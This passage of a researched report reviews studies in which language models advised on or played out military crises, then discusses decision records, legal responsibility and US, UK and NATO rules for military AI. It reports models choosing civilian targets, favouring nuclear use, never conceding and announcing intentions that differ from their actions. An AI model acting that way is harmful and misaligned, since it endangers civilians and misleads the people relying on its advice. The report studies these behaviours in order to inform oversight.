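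The average score was 35. Strong public support raised it by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Universal international condemnation lowered it by 9 points, and heavy civilian deaths lowered it by 6, less than any other negative consequence.

Chupilkin also measured how much the 100 answers to each question varied. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was about 2 points higher when victory was likely and a little under 2 points higher when public support was strong. None of the other five facts made a significant difference. The model was least consistent when it leaned most towards war. One possible reason is that unpromising wars got scores near the bottom of the scale, which left less room for variation. The effect is modest, and it did not appear in the scenario about defending a partner.

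The choice of model made a much larger difference. In the one scenario that Chupilkin gave to several models, the average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A high chance of victory even lowered Sonnet's score.

A model's first answer may also be a poor guide to its later ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 crisis simulations with three models, all of which chose some civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crisis went on, with the average on Drinkall's scale of simulated casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

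### The nuclear simulations of 2026

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, a category that included threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

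GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the final turn of one game with a deadline, Gemini forecast a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 usually did less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Gemini had based its forecast on earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 was not yet about to lose.

Payne also built false signals into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action was told it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

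Admitting doubt did not reliably make the models cautious. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of further escalation, and on the same turn it threatened an all-out nuclear strike.

In Touchent's much simpler experiment, nine models each advised Alpha, the only nuclear power in a board game, on the last move against an opponent that could not retaliate. Each model faced three situations, 30 times in each of four languages. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, the rates were 93% and 17%. When Alpha was losing, language made little difference. Five other models usually recommended a launch in every language.

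The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. When Alpha was winning, adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised Sonnet's nuclear launch rate from 40% to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%. A user might consider such an instruction mere formatting.

### When the same question gets different answers

The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The team turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the threat, and eight models answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons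 in under 2% of answers and chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five answers agree | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
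| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

If answers differ like this, a decision-maker should treat each one as a draft option and ask what assumptions separate it from the others. If three of five runs recommend a threat, that does not mean the threat has a 60% chance of working.

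Agreement between repeated runs can also be misleading. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, on average, has a 33% chance of never doing so in five runs. It takes about 30 runs without a nuclear recommendation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%. A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini gave the steadiest answers in the escalation scenarios but chose nuclear use most often.

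Repeating one prompt also cannot show how much the wording matters. Jensen and colleagues found that the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias. Staff who use a model to explore a crisis should therefore vary the wording, the country and perhaps the language, as well as repeating the question.

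### From the game to a real crisis

These experiments are good evidence that language models give unstable advice about escalation. They are much weaker evidence that AI would cause a war.

In Payne's game, the side that took the more severe action gained territory and a large enough lead won, so a model that made concessions would have lost ground. In the prompt, Touchent told the model that its leaders expected to win and made launching the best move in every situation. The benchmark is more neutral, but its fixed options left out asking for more information, consulting allies and sending a private message, which a sensible adviser would suggest after an uncertain warning. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the effect of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios in which they appeared.

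The models also played leaders or picked moves, whereas a model in real use would advise a person who can ignore it. That person's judgement is an important but incomplete safeguard. Rivera and colleagues warn that decision-makers may come to rely on a model so heavily that they carry out its proposals "with minimal deliberation".

People also escalate crises without advice from language models, as Soviet forces did when they shot down the Korean airliner. Payne compares GPT-5.2's tendency to underestimate its opponents with the miscalculations that preceded the First World War. The 2026 studies had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues did compare people with language models, but those models are now several generations old.

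The most relevant experiment would give officials in a simulated crisis the same AI advice with and without a statement of its uncertainty, then compare how much force they chose and how often they asked for another source. No published study appears to have done this. Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets AI advice, but the task was identifying aircraft. In the 2017 study by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, professionals were more cautious when assessments stated probabilities as numbers, but the assessments did not come from AI.

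### Could AI slow a crisis down?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, and changed only what an ordinary user can control. They scored actions on a scale from −2 for a peaceful act to 60 for a nuclear one.

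| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Asking the model to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Making its answers much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking it to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions, already rare, disappeared when the model had to consider de-escalation. This improvement required fewer than 50 added words, although the countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days.

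But the result also confirms that a model's advice depends heavily on what the user asks for, and a user who wants a show of strength could push the advice the other way. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything could have scored well. The second change, reducing randomness, makes the answers agree more often whether or not the advice is sound, so disagreement between runs becomes less useful as a warning sign.

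AI may be more useful for checking warnings than for recommending a response. Soviet engineers later corrected the 1983 fault by comparing Oko's detections with those of a satellite in a different orbit. Software can make such comparisons in seconds, which would give an officer more time to think, unless commanders use the saved time to act sooner.

Stating uncertainty clearly could have the same calming effect, because "one sensor, radar will confirm or refute within ten minutes" gives a leader a reason to wait. It could also backfire, because a leader who hears that there is a 30% chance of attack may decide to strike first. The former KGB general Oleg Kalugin described the danger in 1983 in similar terms, saying that Soviet leaders might have reasoned that the Americans could attack, so it was better to attack first. A statement of uncertainty in a crisis should therefore also include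 when better evidence will arrive and what the state can safely do until then, such as sheltering its leaders or quietly dispersing its forces.

### What the nuclear states have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

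These commitments are valuable because they rule out handing the final decision to software, but they don't necessarily cover the warnings, summaries and lists of options that lead up to it. If Soviet leaders had launched missiles in 1983 in response to the false warning caused by sunlight on clouds, they would still have kept such a commitment, because a person would have given the order.

A broader agreement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, comes closer to addressing the problem. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues note that it calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand the technology's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training might help a duty officer to doubt a false alarm. The officer would still need a second sensor,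 a few minutes to consult it, and superiors willing to accept a judgement that the alarm is "probably false".

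## Recording the decision and answering for it

Stanislav Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for leaving the duty log blank during the false alarm of 1983. He explained that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. People under that sort of pressure can't keep a good record, so the software has to save most of it for them. Otherwise an inquiry must rely on the memories of people who know how things turned out and may fear blame.

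### What a record should contain

A fair reviewer judges a decision by what people knew, or could have found out, when they made it. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway. He had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to advance there, and the tribunal considered the situation as it had appeared to him. A record of the evidence and its uncertainty lets reviewers test a claim like Rendulic's.

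The example below continues the invented case of the vehicle at the edge of a snowy wood. The drone with the thermal camera has arrived, and the commander has approved a strike.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Commander A approved the strike at 08:13. The missile hit at 08:21. |
| **Model** | Recogniser version 4.2. The supplier tested it in desert and forest, but not in snow. |
| **Inputs and dates** | Camera image, 06:40 today. Thermal video, 08:00–08:08 today. Map of buildings, last checked 14 months ago. |
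| **Score and calibration** | Raw score 0.87. Of 60 similar detections, 39 (65%) were launchers, all in autumn. |
| **Second source** | Engine heat. In trials, the thermal camera found it in 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles. The trials included no heated decoys. |
| **Estimate** | About 97% likely to be a launcher. The unit's minimum is 95%. |
| **Warnings shown** | 06:44: "Not tested in snow." 08:09: "Building 200 m away: record 14 months old." |
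| **Response to the first warning** | Analyst B disregarded the score and examined the image for 11 minutes. |
| **Response to the second warning** | Colonel C, one level above the commander, waived it at 08:11: "Eight minutes of thermal video show nobody near the building." |
| **Advice** | The legal adviser saw no substantial doubt about the vehicle. The policy adviser had no objection. |
| **Time spent** | The commander had the file open for four minutes and the colonel for two. |
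| **Outcome, added three days later** | The vehicle burned out, and images cannot show whether it was a launcher. Unresolved. Nobody has visited the building. |

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting doctrine the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. The roles are separate because a lawful strike can still be a bad idea. It might, for example, anger a country whose help the force needs.

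A reviewer can use this record to find the weak points in the decision. The 97% combines the unit's 65% with the thermal result, but the 65% comes from autumn. If only 40% of such detections in snow were launchers, the same thermal result would give 92%, which is below the unit's minimum. The colonel's reason for waiving the second warning is also poor, because a thermal camera may not detect people under a roof. Both problems deserve attention even if the vehicle turns out to be a launcher and the building turns out to be empty.

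The software should also save a screenshot, because "warning shown" could mean a red banner or a tiny icon. Nobody should be able to change an entry afterwards, and later additions need their own dates. If each record took five minutes to write, 1,000 targets would take 83 hours. Software can fill in the versions, dates, scores, warnings and times, leaving people to write the reasons. A unit should keep full records for a sample of cases in which it chose not to act, or reviewers will see only the mistakes that came from acting.

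### How a warning changes responsibility

A warning on the screen is evidence that the commander knew of a problem. If there was no warning, the fault may lie with the people who built, tested or set up the system.

| What the commander saw | Whose conduct to examine first |
|---|---|
| A specific warning, with time to read it and act | Whoever waived or ignored it |
| The same general warning on most targets | Those who designed the alerts, and the commanders who got used to them |
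| No warning, although a test report described the fault | Whoever had the report and did not pass it on |
| No warning, because nobody had tested an obvious condition such as snow | Developers, testers and the official who accepted the system |
| No warning, and no reasonable test would have found the fault | Possibly nobody, though whoever decided to field the system accepted some risk of surprises |

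A log can prove that a warning was on the screen for 20 seconds, but not that anyone read it. The log is strong evidence against a commander who typed a reason for waiving that warning, and weaker evidence against one who cleared 50 warnings at once.

Responsibility can also extend to the people who choose a targeting platform's settings. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo points out that military planners can select which datasets such a platform uses, and that these platforms can flag old data. Bo argues that failing to set this up correctly would itself break the duty to take feasible precautions. The argument is useful because the settings may have been chosen months before a strike. It fits the Minab case less well, since CNN reported that the alerts worked and commanders bypassed them.

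### The state, the commander and criminal intent

*State responsibility* means a state answers for what its armed forces do. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first, and the state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. If its forces violate the law, it may owe an apology, compensation and a guarantee that the violation will not happen again. However, lawyers disagree about whether a state has broken the law if its forces took all feasible precautions and still made an honest, reasonable mistake. A good decision record would help settle whether the mistake was reasonable.

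*Criminal intent* is much harder to prove. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person must normally intend a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have read this as requiring near certainty. For attacks on civilians, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A commander who attacks after reading "30% likely to be a school" might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but have a defence under the court's.

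Bo notes that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thought the early evidence from Minab would make it hard to argue that those responsible had not at least accepted the risk of an unlawful attack. This goes rather far, because someone who carelessly trusts an old record may never have thought about the risk. The inference is stronger if the person saw a warning about that site and waived it.

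*Command responsibility* makes commanders answerable for crimes by their subordinates if the commanders knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The rule covers fewer AI errors than its name suggests, because software cannot commit a crime and an analyst's honest mistake is not one, but commanders still answer directly for their own orders.

Military discipline covers some of what criminal law leaves out. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges because, it said, they had not known they were attacking a hospital. Many people found this far too lenient. Armed forces need penalties for carelessness if they want people to take warnings seriously, since few cases will meet the standard for a war crime.

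### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control it. If a machine learns its own rules, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do, and Matthias thought it would then be unfair to blame them.

In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong target. The commander cannot foresee which target it will pick, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical because somebody must be able to answer for the deaths in a just war.

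The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the human nearest to a failure will be blamed for it despite having had little control. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person protects the technology and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver from the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

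Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap reply that people and institutions remain answerable because they choose to build, test, buy and use these systems. They can be responsible for taking the risk without having predicted a particular error. If failures are inevitable, as Holland Michel argued, whoever fields the system has accepted that some will happen.

One case shows how these ideas differ. Suppose operators have 20 seconds to approve or reject each target. One target has a 90-word warning beside it, and the last line says that the model often mistakes farm lorries for launchers in snow. At 240 words a minute, reading the warning takes about 22 seconds, not counting time to look at the image. The operator approves the target, and the strike kills a farmer.

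The developers had predicted this error and written it down, so Matthias's argument, which concerns failures that nobody could have foreseen, does not apply. Sparrow's point about programmers is more relevant. The developers' warning did not effectively reach the operator, but the armed force that bought the system received it and had months to read it, so much of the responsibility passes to the buyer.

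Elish's idea fits best. The log would read "warning displayed, target approved", and a lazy inquiry could stop at operator error. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official position that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That position would allow an inquiry to stop there. It is correct but incomplete, and an inquiry should also examine the developers and testers.

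The critics' reply helps to identify who else should answer for the decision. These people include whoever set the 20-second limit, whoever put the most important fact in the last line, and whoever approved the display without timing how long it took to read. Any of them could have found the problem by timing a reader. The operator shares the blame if rejecting the target was a realistic option, but much less if superiors punished people for slowing down.

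This reply is weak in practice because when a dozen people share responsibility, each can point to the others, and the institution that ought to answer often runs the inquiry. A partial remedy is to have a named official sign for the time limit and the wording of the warnings, and to record that name.

### Caveats for cover, and commanders who would rather not know

If a warning can move blame from its author to its reader, authors will write more warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Putting a warning on all 1,000 protects the author, but each output with a warning still has only a 5% chance of being wrong. If the author instead puts warnings on only 100 outputs, and 40 of those are wrong, the chance is 40%, and the reader has good reason to check them.

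A blanket caveat should therefore not protect its author. A useful warning includes the condition, its effect on this output and a possible check, as in "Not tested in snow; often confuses farm lorries with launchers; look for a launch tube". A unit can also count how often each warning leads someone to find an error, and reword or remove those that never do. But a warning about a rare disaster may be worth keeping even if it has never been right.

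Commanders have the opposite incentive. If a recorded warning is evidence of what they knew, they may prefer a system that gives no warnings, or hint to their staff that they want briefings without them. Avoiding warnings gives them only limited legal protection. Command responsibility covers what a commander should have known, and the duty to verify targets still applies when alerts are switched off. The software should record who changed the alert settings and when, so that there is also evidence of attempts to avoid warnings.

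Recording every waiver may also make staff too cautious, or lead them to paste "operational necessity" into every box. Civil aviation deals with a similar problem by separating safety investigations, which are meant to prevent future accidents, from proceedings about blame. An armed force could do the same and treat a specific, honest reason for a waiver as evidence of care, even if the decision turned out badly. But it should not promise immunity, because victims are entitled to have someone answer for recklessness.

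### What the rules require

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets newer policy for AI across the US military and intelligence agencies. Britain's equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. Countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, and NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021.

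| Text | Traceability | Testing | Human judgement | Mentions uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US Directive 3000.09** | Relevant staff can audit and explain the technology and data sources | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts; monitoring after fielding | "Appropriate levels" of judgement over the use of force | No |
| **US memorandum NSPM-11** | No record of individual decisions | Testing and validation, with standard methods due within 120 days | An intact chain of command, and the ability to monitor and correct systems | No |
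| **UK JSP 936** | Labels on products made with AI; recorded reasons for choosing AI where the risk is major | Evidence in proportion to how far people rely on the system | Meaningful human control, suited to the context | Yes |
| **NATO principles** | Understandable applications and methods for reviewing them | Testing within defined uses, throughout the system's life | Appropriate judgement and care; clear human responsibility | No |
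| **UN guiding principles** | Nothing specific | Risk assessments and legal reviews of new weapons | People keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons | No |

JSP 936 states that where there is considerable uncertainty, for example because conditions are changing quickly, the owners of the resulting risk must understand the uncertainty and communicate the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. This is compulsory, because the document uses "must" for requirements and "should" for good practice. But the requirement does not specify a calibrated score, a standard term or an on-screen warning. British and American intelligence standards are much more specific about how analysts must explain uncertainty.

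JSP 936 also covers decision-support systems, including recognition software and tools that propose courses of action. Where AI advises an operator, teams should identify the operator's other sources of information to understand how much influence the AI has. For high-risk products, whoever owns the risk of the decision should have access to information about how developers built and tested the AI.

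The American directive has a narrower scope. It covers only weapon systems, so it appears to include software inside a weapon that suggests or ranks targets, but not a separate targeting platform such as Maven. The directive requires tests that provide "sufficient confidence" but gives no number for it. It also requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which could supply that number.

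CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should treat the software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would close an important gap for software that acts alone, but the proposed definition applies only when the system can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It would not cover a platform whose targets a person approves after a 20-second glance.

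### Rules on paper and in practice

NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September 2026, so a newer version may already be in force. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Pentagon about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would limit the danger if the update shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement (Gallego, 2026). NSPM-11 itself requires rigorous testing and training on AI's limitations, but its section on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not mistaken strikes.

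The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the directive's senior reviews of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Officials give a waiver for a whole weapon system more thought when somebody else will see it, and the same is true of a decision about a single target.

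Pentagon AI projects do not consistently follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody can fill in the calibration line of a decision record. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

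The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that seventeen defence organisations have each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, who submits a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. These officers oversee governance and do not certify individual systems. The ministry describes its progress as "at a formative stage", and a note at the front of JSP 936 states that many of the supporting tools are still in development. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936.

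The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have moved slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), international forums have no agreed definition of these systems. States asked the negotiators to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in November 2026. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so they largely exclude software that only recommends targets to a person.

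None of the provisions described here requires a record like the specimen for each AI-assisted decision. A commander can still require one in the orders for an operation, and a buyer can write automatic logging into the contract.
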